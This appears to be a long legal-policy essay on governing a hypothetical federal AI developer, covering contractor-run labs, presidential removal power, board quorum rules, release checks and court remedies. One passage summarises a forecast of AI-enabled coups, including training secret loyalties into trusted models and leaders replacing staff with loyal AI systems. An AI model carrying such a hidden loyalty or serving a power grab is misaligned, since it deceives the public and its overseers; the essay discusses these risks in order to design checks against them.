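If Congress dropped the Federal AI Corporation and made the seized developer a government-owned laboratory with a private operator, the government would own the computers, data and model weights. It would need a Senate-confirmed administrator, with a federal release director under that administrator.

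| Subject | What the contractor could do | What a federal official would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Propose projects, design models and carry out training runs | The budget, the goals and any limit on the size of a run |
| Safety testing | Test models and report the results | The standard a model must meet |
| Release | Recommend for or against | Whether to release the model, and to whom |
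| Weights | Store them, guard them and log access | Who may receive a copy |
| Military use | Adapt the model and explain its limits | Which forces may use it, and for what |
| Rival developers | Give technical advice, if it has no stake in the outcome | Whether to grant a license or punish a violation |

The purchasing rules don't mention releasing an AI model. The nearest item they list is deciding agency policy, which would probably cover a first public release but might not cover a routine update. The contract could let the operator make small updates within written limits and require it to send everything else to the release director.

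An agency may let a contractor dispose of government property at prices within a set range, so it could probably let the operator sell access to a model on the same basis. Weights are harder to classify, because the government still has its own copy after giving one to somebody else. A court might doubt that giving out a copy counts as disposing of property, so the contract should expressly require federal approval for it.

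The chain of command would cross from public officials to private staff at the contract:

| | Federal officials | Link | Private staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | President → energy secretary → NNSA administrator → field office manager and contracting officer | Triad's contract | Laboratory director → deputy directors → staff |
| An AI laboratory | President → energy secretary → AI administrator → release director and contracting officer | Operator's contract | Laboratory director → heads of research, training and testing → staff |

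The government would need its own experts, because an official who could not understand the test results would be unlikely to spot a bad recommendation.

### How much independence would it give?

The best argument for a contractor is that it could hire researchers without civil service procedures and pay them more than normal government salaries. The conflict-of-interest statute that makes share ownership awkward for federal employees also would not apply to its staff, though the contract would need its own rules. Triad and its parent organizations, for example, must follow an approved conflict-of-interest plan and report on it every year.

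Pay at the laboratories is still limited. The government reimburses a senior manager's pay only up to a ceiling set by Congress. Until a 2025 revision, Triad also could not spend more than 2 percent of its salary bill on an incentive plan, according to the Department of Energy's *Modification No. P00195* (2025). A laboratory under limits like these would not keep researchers who can earn tens of millions of dollars elsewhere unless Congress raised the limits or the operator paid the difference itself.

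The contract would also give the White House less direct control over the laboratory. A President who disliked a safety report could not directly dismiss the researcher who wrote it. The department would have to invoke the contract, with the energy secretary's approval, and the operator could object publicly. Replacing the operator would take longer, since at Los Alamos about a year passed between the call for bids and the handover.

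None of this binds the President as lawful removal protection would. The President can dismiss the energy secretary and, after *Slaughter*, almost certainly the AI administrator too. Their successors could stop the work, cut the fee, demand a new laboratory director or end the contract. If the President wanted to release a model over the laboratory director's objection, nobody would need to remove the director, because the federal release director would make that decision.

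Congress could give the operator more protection by requiring the department to give notice and reasons before ending the contract. This requirement would be easier to defend than tenure for federal officials, because it would regulate how the government buys services and leave the President free to dismiss anyone in the executive branch. The requirement would be much harder to defend if the operator also made release decisions.

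The contractor's independence also has drawbacks. If the operator were the seized company under a new name, it might be the only organization able to do the work, in which case the government could not credibly threaten to replace it. It might also still sell its own models, which would give it a reason to keep its best ideas for itself. A university or nonprofit that took over the existing staff would have a weaker conflict of interest, but less experience building frontier models.

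### Security and accountability failures

In October 2006, police searching a mobile home found classified Los Alamos documents, on paper and on a memory stick, that a subcontractor's employee had taken home. The Energy Department sought a $3 million penalty from the University of California, which ran the laboratory when the employee took them. Someone could take an AI developer's weights in much the same way, and one copy might be enough to give a rival country the model.

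Contractors have also been responsible for serious accidents. In 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground repository, forcing it to close for almost three years. NNSA paid the laboratory's operator only about a tenth of the fee it could have earned that year.

The government can replace a laboratory contractor more easily than it can find a completely new one. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from the Second World War until 2006, when the department handed it to a for-profit company. Triad replaced that company in 2018. Exchange Monitor reported that both changes were meant to improve safety and management. But the university was a partner in the for-profit company and now owns a third of Triad.

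Reviews under Triad have been more favorable. The *LANL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2023) found that Triad had exceeded almost all its objectives for one group of goals in fiscal 2020. It also praised Triad's help with the cleanup after a radioactive cesium leak in Seattle in 2019. Good marks can mean that a laboratory has improved, but an agency that depends on one operator also has a reason to avoid confronting it. An AI contract should therefore require outside experts to test the operator's security and report to Congress as well as to the department.

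### The Genesis Mission

The government's largest program for AI in science already works partly through contractor-run laboratories. The White House announced the program, called the Genesis Mission, in November 2025, with the goal of doubling scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

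The Department of Energy chooses the Genesis Mission's projects, and laboratories, universities and companies carry them out. It selected 297 in the first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia are building two supercomputers for Los Alamos (Bennet, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2026).

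A federal AI laboratory would need the same division of work, with federal officials setting the program and private staff doing the research. But Genesis mainly applies AI to scientific problems. Its officials have not had to decide who may release a frontier model to the public, or whether the armed forces may use one that its builders consider unsafe.

Gil has rejected reports that the department was diverting other research funds to Genesis. Whether or not those reports are true, a contractor cannot protect a laboratory from pressure over funding, because the laboratory's budget depends on Congress and on officials who answer to the President.

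## What limits a President who can fire everyone at the top?

A President who can dismiss the directors of a federalized AI developer can probably get it to do most of what the White House wants. The remaining limits are rules that require the President to get someone else's cooperation, such as that of a director from another party, a second department, Congress or a judge. None of these limits is as strong as the directors' protection from removal was, and several depend on officials whom the President can also dismiss.

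### Why one person's control of AI is a special worry

A President who wants to misuse the government normally needs thousands of people to help. Soldiers and tax inspectors can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly, but capable AI could do much of their work without such resistance. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that a very small group could therefore seize power even in an established democracy. It describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader, somebody could train a secret loyalty into a model that other people trust, or a few people could get exclusive use of AI abilities such as cyberattack and strategic planning. A single federal developer that trained the models, chose who received them and supplied the armed forces could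 make all three easier.

A 2026 forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at an opportune moment. It also predicts that rivals and open models will catch up quickly, which would weaken any one leader's advantage but give more people the means of disruption. Both works are forecasts, since nobody has tried to take over a government this way.

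A board that nobody can dismiss would be dangerous for the same reasons. Forethought's argument applies to the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. Voters could never remove seven tenured directors who controlled the most capable models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court relied on the same idea when it said the public must know whom to fire. Justice Gorsuch, who joined that opinion, added that "while electoral accountability is a good thing, it cannot be the only thing."

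Elections are a weak check on this danger. They come every four years, a second-term President does not face another, and a leader who controlled the models might use them to influence the vote. The sensible aim is a developer that neither the President nor the board, acting alone, can put to such uses.

### Dismissing an official and making the decision

Suppose the charter gives the board the power to decide whether to release a model's weights, and the board decides against it. The President can dismiss the directors. Government lawyers have disagreed for two centuries about whether the President can also overrule them and sign the release. Attorney General Wirt advised in 1823 that a President who performed a duty the law had given to someone else would break the law. In 1855 Attorney General Cushing wrote that no department head could lawfully act against the President's will.

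The closest Supreme Court case is *Kendall v. United States* (1838). Congress had ordered the Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, to credit some mail contractors with whatever a Treasury lawyer found they were owed. Kendall withheld part of the money, and the Court held that he had to credit it. The Court called it "an alarming doctrine" that Congress could not impose duties on executive officers, and said that the law, not the President, controlled a duty like this one. But the statute left Kendall no choice, so the case offers much less guidance on decisions that call for judgment, such as whether to release a model.

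President Jackson's fight with the Second Bank shows the distinction in practice. The statute kept the government's money in the Bank unless the treasury secretary ordered otherwise and gave Congress the reasons. In 1833, Jackson wanted the money moved. One secretary refused, and Jackson replaced him with William Duane. Duane also refused, because Congress had given the discretion to the secretary. Jackson dismissed him and installed Roger Taney, who gave the order almost at once. The Senate censured Jackson and refused to confirm Taney as treasury secretary. Jackson got his way, but it took three secretaries and happened in public view.

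A century later the same rule changed the outcome when Franklin Roosevelt wanted to let Germany buy American helium before the Second World War. Robert Jackson, one of the government's senior lawyers, advised him that the decision belonged to the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, who would not allow the sale. Roosevelt could have fired Ickes, but he chose to keep him and give up the sale.

Strauss (2007), in *Overseer, or “The Decider”?*, draws on both episodes to argue that in ordinary domestic administration the President supervises and the official named in the statute decides. Strauss argues that an official who knows the decision is legally theirs will think differently about a call from the White House than one who believes the call is an order. People who value loyalty can easily lose sight of this distinction in private.

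Kagan, who had worked in the Clinton White House, agrees in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that Congress may keep a decision away from the President but thinks it usually hasn't. When a law gives a choice to an ordinary executive official and doesn't say otherwise, Kagan would normally read it as letting the President direct that choice, on the grounds that presidential direction makes government more accountable and effective. This presumption doesn't cover the heads of independent agencies. Kovacs, in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship* (2021), argues that reading statutes this way let Kagan bypass the constitutional objections to a President usurping power.

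A third group of scholars thinks the Constitution lets the President make any executive decision, whatever the statute says. *Slaughter* supports their view, because Chief Justice Roberts wrote that such officers "exercise the President's power, not their own". If that is literally true, the President could presumably use the power directly. But the case was only about removal, and it relied heavily on *Myers*, which left room for duties "peculiarly and specifically committed to the discretion of a particular officer". Strauss's view probably has less support on the Court than it did in 2007, but a court could still enforce a statute that clearly assigns a decision to a particular officer.

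The charter should therefore say that only the board may make the release decision. This matters more if Congress takes the safer course of making the directors removable at will. Under Kagan's approach, protection from dismissal was the usual sign that Congress wanted officials to decide for themselves, and without that protection a court would look for another sign.

A release that the President ordered personally might escape review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act lets courts set aside unreasonable agency decisions, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Act.

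### The 2025 order on independent agencies

President Trump's Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), extended White House control to agencies that had mostly been outside it. These agencies must submit significant regulations for review before publishing them, send their strategic plans to the White House budget office for clearance, and employ a White House liaison. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

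In the order, the President does not claim the power to make the agencies' decisions, and the order preserves "the authority granted by law" to an agency or its head. But its section on legal interpretation binds every executive branch employee to the President's and the Attorney General's views on questions of law, and nobody may present a different view as the government's position without permission. If an AI charter allowed a release only when the risk was "acceptable", the order would let the President tell the directors what "acceptable" meant, but not sign the release.

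### Five votes on a seven-member board

The example charter allows no more than four of its seven directors to come from one party. Suppose Congress added both voting rules that the Congressional Research Service suggested, requiring five directors to take part before the board can act and five yes votes before it releases a model. The table assumes that the President's party holds all four seats it is allowed and that the President dismisses only directors from outside it.

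| Directors in office | From the President's party | From outside it | What a release needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Four | Three | One of the three outsiders |
| Six | Four | Two | One of the two |
| Five | Four | One | The only outsider left |
| Four | Four | None | Impossible, because the board has no quorum |

The charter must require the votes of five directors, not five-sevenths of those present, so that the President cannot reduce the number of votes needed by dismissing directors. Each dismissal then leaves fewer people who could supply the fifth vote, and after the third, the seven-member board cannot act at all.

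The protection depends on the Senate being willing to reject a cooperative outsider for one of the empty seats, though it forces a delay and a public vote either way. It also depends on the party limit, which courts may strike down. Without that limit, a President could fill all seven seats with members of one party.

Courts enforce quorums. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members could not decide cases for the National Labor Relations Board. Two members had by then issued almost 600 decisions. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed a member, Gwynne Wilcox, which again left the board with two members, one short of a quorum. The board lacked a quorum for most of that year. Its staff kept investigating complaints, but nobody could rule on appeals, so anyone who benefited from delay could appeal and wait.

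The Federal AI Corporation could have a similar gap. If the release director decides and the board can only block, a board without a quorum cannot block anything. The President could dismiss three directors, and the release director could then approve models with no one able to intervene. That would also undermine the argument that the release director is an inferior officer, which depends on supervision. The charter should state that no release takes effect while the board lacks a quorum.

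Under that clause, a board that loses its quorum can't release anything new. That is a good result when waiting is safe, as it nearly always is with weights, which nobody can take back once they are released. But delay is sometimes dangerous. The easiest such case to handle is withdrawing a harmful model, since the charter can let junior staff or a few directors order it without a quorum.

The harder case is when safety requires a release. Suppose a hostile government obtains a model that finds flaws in power-grid software, and the corporation has a better one that could help utilities find them first. If only four directors were left, the board could not give utilities access to it. Congress could let three directors approve a release to named defenders for 30 days, never including the weights. A President would be tempted to call every release an emergency, so the exception would need a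 short list of permitted recipients and an end date that the same three directors could not extend. I would accept some risk of being too slow, because a broad exception would soon replace the rule.

### Duties that a court can enforce

Congress can also restrict what anyone at the corporation may do, whoever appoints them. Under *Kendall*, duties are most enforceable when they leave no room for judgment. A judge can check whether the corporation has obeyed a rule such as "No release until the board has received the results of these three tests". If the rule were "No release of an unsafe model", the decision would fall to whoever interprets "unsafe", which under the 2025 order is ultimately the President. However, the three tests may be out of date within a year, and a dangerous model could pass them.

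Procedural rules can bind the White House even when the President can fire everyone involved. In 1992 a committee of mostly Cabinet secretaries and other senior officials exempted timber sales in Oregon from the Endangered Species Act. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had secretly pressured the committee's members. The President could fire nearly all of them, but the law required them to base their decision on a formal record. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the President and White House staff could not lobby the members in private, and ordered a hearing into the allegations. A charter that required a formal record for each major release would give the corporation's directors similar protection.

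Courts are a slow and partial check, however. The challenger must show a concrete injury, which is difficult for someone who fears what a model might do. The government may also say that the evidence is secret. A ruling six months after a model's weights are released could not undo the release, so Congress would have to specify who may sue and require a waiting period before release in which a judge could act.

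### Second signatures and notice to Congress

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators wanted to protect deposits above the insurance limit. The law required two-thirds votes at both the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve, plus the agreement of the treasury secretary, who had to consult the President. The regulators got these approvals over a weekend, so requiring several approvals need not cause a long delay.

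A charter could likewise require both the board and the energy secretary to approve a military release. If the President can dismiss the people who give both approvals, the second may add little protection. Of the bodies that approved the bank rescue, only the Federal Reserve has leaders whose protection from removal the Supreme Court has upheld. Still, a second approval would put the proposal before another department's staff and might force the President to replace two people instead of one. Congress's own officers could not give the second approval, but Congress could require a judge's warrant before anyone used a model to search a particular person's private data, since judges already issue warrants.

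A requirement to give Congress advance notice is a weaker limit on the President. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President must tell Congress about large weapons sales 15 or 30 days ahead, depending on the buyer. That gives members time to object in public, hold hearings or pass a law against the sale. But the Act has an emergency exception, and in May 2019 the Trump administration used it to push through 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed resolutions to stop some of the sales, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

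Notice of a weights release would have the same limits. The charter could at least leave out the emergency exception for weights. It should also require that the notice go to leaders of both parties, so that a friendly majority could not keep it to itself.

### Money that runs out

The Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, because the framers feared a standing army in the hands of one person. Justice Gorsuch calls Congress's control of spending the most notable tool it still has. A President can veto a repeal, but either chamber alone can let funding lapse by refusing to pass the next bill.

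If its charter let it keep what it earned from selling models, however, an AI corporation could run for years without an appropriation. To control its funding, Congress would have to require it to pay its revenue into the Treasury and request a budget each year, which would make it a less flexible business.

Presidents also have some control over money that Congress has approved. The 2025 order directs the White House budget office to adjust independent agencies' spending plans to fit the President's priorities, and lets the office forbid spending on particular activities where the law allows. The office could cut off money for safety testing while funding training runs. A President who does not want to spend money can also use its expiry date to avoid doing so. In August 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel about $4 billion in foreign aid so late in the budget year that the money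 would expire before Congress had to act, and the Supreme Court let the administration withhold it. Congress should therefore give safety testing its own budget line with no expiry date, and fund training through one that expires.

### People who look and report

An inspector general is the check best suited to finding a hidden loyalty or a secret instruction, if the office can read the training records and the logs of who asked the models for what. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. A court had approved every application without learning of these problems. But the report came more than two years after the wiretaps began, and a President can dismiss inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

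Publishing safety findings informs people the President doesn't control. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, but a federal corporation would probably be immune from that state law unless Congress said otherwise, and an administration could classify embarrassing findings. The corporation's charter would therefore need its own publication rule, with a narrow exception for secrets.

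OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation before release, with the findings made public. The evaluator, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that the evaluator has enough staff to keep up. An administration that wanted less scrutiny could leave posts empty. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. That is a stronger check on a private company, but at a federal developer, the official with the power to block would usually answer to the President too.

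For a federal developer I would reverse OpenAI's default, at least for weights, so that a release waits until the evaluation is finished. The administration would then have a reason to staff the evaluator properly.

### Keeping the White House out of particular cases

A 1998 law, section 7217 of the tax code, makes it a crime for the President, the Vice President, their staff and most Cabinet officers to ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Any IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. Under this law, the President may still set tax policy and dismiss the head of the IRS.

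The same idea would fit an AI developer well. Congress could bar the White House from asking the corporation to use a model against a named person, company, news organization or party, or to train a model to favor one. The White House could still set general priorities, such as putting biology or cyber defense first. This ban would be easier to obey and enforce than a general rule against political influence, because an employee who received such a request would know at once that it was improper. The duty to report would also protect staff who did not want to help.

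Section 7217 of the tax code has gaps. It exempts the Attorney General, and any prosecution would have to come from the Justice Department, which answers to the President. In *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave former Presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts, so the threat of prison falls mainly on aides, whom a President can pardon. The law is also harder to enforce against public pressure than against a private call. In May 2025 President Trump announced online that the government would take away Harvard's tax exemption, and critics cited the law.

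A President could also argue, after *Slaughter*, that Congress may not stop the head of the executive branch from talking to subordinates about their work. The argument would be strongest for military uses and weakest for a request to target a political opponent. Congress could reduce the risk by applying the ban to White House staff and making it an offense for the corporation's employees to carry out a forbidden request. The law would then still apply to the corporation's engineers if a court exempted the President.

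## What happens if a court finds the leadership unlawful?

If the Federal AI Corporation refused a company a license, the company could sue, arguing that the people who made the decision held their jobs unlawfully. If the corporation had appointed an official improperly, a court would usually set the decision aside and have someone else decide again. If the appointment was proper but Congress had given the official unlawful protection from dismissal, the decision would usually stand.

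### When the appointment was wrong

In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), James Ryder appealed his Coast Guard court-martial conviction to a three-judge panel. A Transportation Department lawyer had appointed two of the judges without the power to do so. A higher military court agreed that the appointments were invalid but let the panel's decision stand, because the judges had appeared to hold their offices validly. The Supreme Court unanimously gave Ryder a new hearing before a properly appointed panel.

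The Court went further in *Lucia*. An improperly appointed SEC judge had heard the case against Raymond Lucia, whom the SEC fined $300,000 and barred for life from the investment business. The Court ordered a new hearing before a different judge, even if the SEC had since properly appointed the first one, because a judge who has already decided a case can hardly consider it afresh. It also wanted to give people a reason to challenge improper appointments.

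An objection to unlawful leadership must be timely. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the Court excused Social Security claimants who first objected in court, partly because the agency's own judges could not have fixed the problem. An AI company with good lawyers may not get the same leniency, so it should object at its first hearing.

A court that finds an agency's leadership unlawful does not always void its past acts. In *Buckley* the justices let the Federal Election Commission's earlier acts stand and gave Congress 30 days to reconstitute the commission. Congress missed the deadline even after it was extended, and the commission went without its main powers for about two months. In *Ryder* the Court declined to make that leniency a general rule.

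### Ratification

An agency can sometimes save a decision by ratification, in which a properly appointed official approves what an improperly appointed one did. After the Senate confirmed Richard Cordray as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, he ratified his earlier actions under a recess appointment of doubtful validity. The Ninth Circuit accepted this ratification in the Bureau's case against a lawyer who sold mortgage relief.

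An official can ratify a decision only while they still have the power to make it. After losing to the NRA Political Victory Fund in 1993, the Federal Election Commission petitioned the Supreme Court without the required permission from the Solicitor General. The Solicitor General approved the petition after the filing deadline, and the Court held that this was too late. An AI charter could create the same problem if it treated a license application as granted after 90 days without a valid refusal.

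Ratification works better for chip contracts and general rules than for hearings, because *Lucia* requires a new decision-maker, not just a new signature. The Vacancies Act also forbids ratifying some acts of acting officials who served unlawfully.

### When only the protection was wrong

In *Collins*, shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sued to undo a 2012 deal that sent nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Court agreed that the housing agency's director had unlawful protection from removal but refused to treat the director's actions as void. The President had properly appointed the confirmed directors who carried out the deal, so they had authority to do it whether or not he could dismiss them. An improperly appointed official, by contrast, never receives that authority.

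The shareholders could still win if the removal protection had harmed them. For example, the Court said, a President might try to dismiss a director and be stopped by a court, or might say publicly that he would dismiss the director if the statute did not prevent it. The Fifth Circuit later required evidence that the President wanted to remove the official for a reason connected to the challenged decision, but believed the law prevented it.

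It is very hard to prove that an unlawful limit on the president's power to fire an official caused harm. In 2021 Donald Trump, by then out of office, wrote that he would have fired the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency and sold the government's stake in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The companies' shareholders relied on his letter in court and still lost.

Justice Gorsuch objected in *Collins* that an official whom the President cannot control lacks lawful authority, whether the defect is in the official's appointment or in the protection from removal. He also thought judges would have to guess what a President would have done under a different law. Gamboa (2025), in *Illegitimacy Here and Now*, argues that some lower courts have read *Collins* too broadly and set an "almost insurmountable" burden of proof. Nachmany, in a Yale Law Journal Forum response, also finds that they have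 set the burden quite high. A company has little reason to sue if it can win the constitutional argument and still get no remedy.

The better defense of *Collins* is practical. After *Slaughter*, dozens of commissions probably have invalid removal provisions. If every decision by their members were void, companies could reopen decades of orders and settlements, even though Presidents had chosen those members and the Senate had confirmed them.

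### Repairing the statute

When part of an agency's charter is unlawful, courts usually strike out that part and leave the rest in force, under the doctrine of severability. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the accounting board kept its powers, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will. In *Seila Law*, seven justices agreed to strike out the removal protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and keep the bureau running. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would only have refused to enforce the bureau's demand for the law firm's documents. The firm won but still had to comply with the demand, because the bureau's director ratified it and the Ninth Circuit enforced it.

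The dissenters in *Slaughter* argued that Congress would not have created such commissions without their independence. The Supreme Court replied in a footnote that this matters only to severability, which was not before it. The dissenters could still argue in a later case that Congress "would have preferred no [agency] at all" to one whose members the President can dismiss at will. A rival could likewise argue that the Federal AI Corporation's licensing power should fall along with its directors' protection from removal. The rival would probably lose if the charter contained an ordinary severability clause.

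In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court chose a different remedy and let the Patent Office Director review the patent judges' decisions. The Federal Circuit had earlier tried making the judges removable at will. Arthrex could ask the acting Director for a new hearing but was not entitled to one, because the constitutional problem was the limit on the Director's power, not the commerce secretary's appointment of the judges.

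### Can a lawsuit stop the agency first?

Companies often try to stop a proceeding before it starts because relief afterward is uncertain. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let a maker of police body cameras challenge the FTC's structure in a trial court without first finishing the agency's case. It called being subject to an illegitimate proceeding a "here-and-now injury" that no later ruling can remedy. The Court decided only which court could hear the claim and did not address when a judge should halt the agency.

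Appeals courts disagree about whether challengers must show that a removal protection would affect the outcome. In *Space Exploration Technologies Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025), the SpaceX case discussed earlier, the Fifth Circuit majority did not require the employers to show this. It confined the *Collins* test to suits over past decisions. The labor board argued that a court could sever the protection, but the judges said severance had to wait until a final ruling.

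Judge Wiener, dissenting on the board members' protection from removal, replied that a properly appointed official is legitimate whether the challenger is attacking a past decision or a future one. The Second, Sixth and Tenth Circuits also require a company to show that the protection affects its case. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of labor unions, described the disagreement between the circuits to the Supreme Court as a "square circuit split".

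In *Care One v. NLRB* (2026), the Second Circuit again refused to halt a labor case, because the hearing before the challenged judge was over and lawfully appointed board members would consider every question afresh. Waiting can also hurt a challenger. According to law.co, plaintiffs asked a trial court on August 6, 2026, to halt a Labor Department proceeding that had been running for more than two years, and one issue was whether the delay undermined their claim of urgent harm.

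The Fifth Circuit's rule gives *Axon* practical effect, since a challenger who must wait may have no remedy left under *Collins*. But *Slaughter* has made the rule less useful against agency heads, because a company can hardly complain that the corporation's directors are beyond the President's control if the President can already dismiss them. The rule would matter more in a challenge to a licensing judge who is protected from removal, and a rival based in Texas could probably sue there to use it.

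### Officials who sue for their jobs

Dismissed officials want to stay in office during the lawsuit because a victory two years later may bring only back pay. In May 2025, a Supreme Court majority let the President keep a labor board member and a merit board member out of office while they sued (*Trump v. Wilcox*). The majority saw a greater risk in letting a removed officer exercise executive power than in keeping out one who was wrongfully removed. It also wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements. In July, the Court applied the same reasoning to three consumer product safety commissioners, saying that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case, as Howe reported for SCOTUSblog.

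Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Copyright Office, had more success. The White House dismissed her by email the day after her office released a report on AI. The President allegedly disagreed with the report's recommendations, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025). That court allowed her to stay in office during her lawsuit, and the Supreme Court left the order in force without ruling on the merits.

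In *Cook*, the government argued that courts could award back pay but could not keep a dismissed governor in office. The Supreme Court (2026) disagreed. It accepted that courts of equity, which issue orders instead of awarding damages, historically could not decide who held an office. But they could protect the person already in it until another court decided. Without that power, a President could remove a governor for an absurd reason and keep control of the seat until the case ended.

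The Congressional Research Service reads *Cook* as letting a court keep an official in place if the official meets the usual test for a preliminary order, which includes showing that they will probably win the case. The corporation's directors would fail that test while they had licensing power. A safety evaluator with valid protection against removal might pass it. But Lisa Cook had never left her post, so an evaluator whom security had already escorted out might have a harder case.

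Keeping an official in office also creates a risk for the corporation. If a judge kept a licensing official in place and a higher court later upheld the dismissal, a company refused a license in the meantime could cite the first *Collins* example. If the dismissal was instead unlawful, a company could argue that the job was never vacant and that the replacement had no right to it.

### A refused license and a released model

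Suppose the Federal AI Corporation denies a rival a license in March. In April it begins selling access to a new model on its own servers, and in May it publishes the model's weights. The following January, a court rules on whether the corporation's leadership is lawful.

| Fault | License refusal | Model on the corporation's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive, not the board, appointed the deciding officials | The court sets it aside and orders a new hearing before someone else | The court can suspend access until a proper official decides | The court can void the decision but cannot recall the copies |
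| The directors had unlawful for-cause protection | It stands unless the rival proves harm | Access continues unless a challenger proves harm | No practical remedy |
| No superior could review the decision | The rival can ask the board to review it | The board can review the release and withdraw the model | The board can stop further distribution only |

The new official might refuse the rival a license again after a new hearing, and the rival would have lost at least ten months in an industry where models become outdated quickly. It probably could not recover its lost profits, because the government is generally immune from damages unless Congress agrees to pay them. The rival's due process claim, that a competitor may not regulate it, would be more useful because replacing the official would not fix that problem.

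The rival would also struggle to challenge the release, because it would have to show that the model had injured it, perhaps by taking its customers. If the rival won but hospitals depended on the model, a court might leave it available while officials reconsidered the release.

The unlawful removal protection would matter least, because a President who knew about *Slaughter* could not easily claim that the charter had prevented a dismissal. The rival would need evidence such as a public statement that the President wanted to remove the directors over this license but thought the law protected them.

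A court order about the weights is useful only before they are published, so the charter should add public notice and a fast route to court to its waiting period. A challenge to the release director's appointment could stop the release if brought in April, but not in June, after publication.

### Clauses that limit the damage

Under a standard severability clause, like the one in the labor board's statute, if a court finds one provision invalid, the rest remains in force. Courts presume that Congress intended this result. The clause would let the corporation keep running its computers and paying its staff after a ruling against its leaders.

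It would also leave the President with all the power Congress had meant to give an independent board, as Justice Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter*. Torti (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch's Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*, urges Congress to assert its full authority over the federal bureaucracy now. Congress has not yet created an AI corporation, so it can deal with the problem in the charter.

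Congress could tie the licensing power to the directors' protection from removal, so that if a court strikes out one, the other lapses. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the lead opinion indicated that courts should normally follow a clause of this kind. But the directors' protection is almost certainly void, so the first lawsuit would probably end the licensing power too. A Congress that wanted licensing to last should give it to officials whom the President can openly dismiss, and write limits into the power itself.

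A fallback provision specifies what replaces an arrangement that a court invalidates. Under the deficit law in *Bowsher*, if a court stopped the Comptroller General from ordering cuts, a joint committee would propose them and Congress would vote on them as ordinary legislation. Defenders of the Comptroller General's role asked the Court to preserve it by striking down Congress's older power to dismiss him. The Court refused because Congress had already chosen the fallback. An AI charter could similarly transfer release decisions to the board if a court found the release director's appointment invalid, and suspend all releases of model weights if it found the board's own appointments invalid.

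The charter also needs to name an interim decision-maker for the weeks when nobody else can lawfully act. The energy secretary, the natural interim head on the first day, could fill this role too. Congress might authorize the secretary for up to 120 days to withdraw a model, extend existing licenses and pay suppliers, but not to refuse a license or release weights.

Finally, Congress should protect the people who relied on the corporation. If a court found that an improperly appointed official had granted licenses, the companies holding them might be training models without valid permission. A clause could keep those licenses in force, as the Court did with the election commission's past acts in *Buckley*, until a lawful official reviewed them. It should not cover refusals, because companies that were refused licenses have the most reason to challenge an unlawful appointment and would otherwise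 gain nothing by winning.
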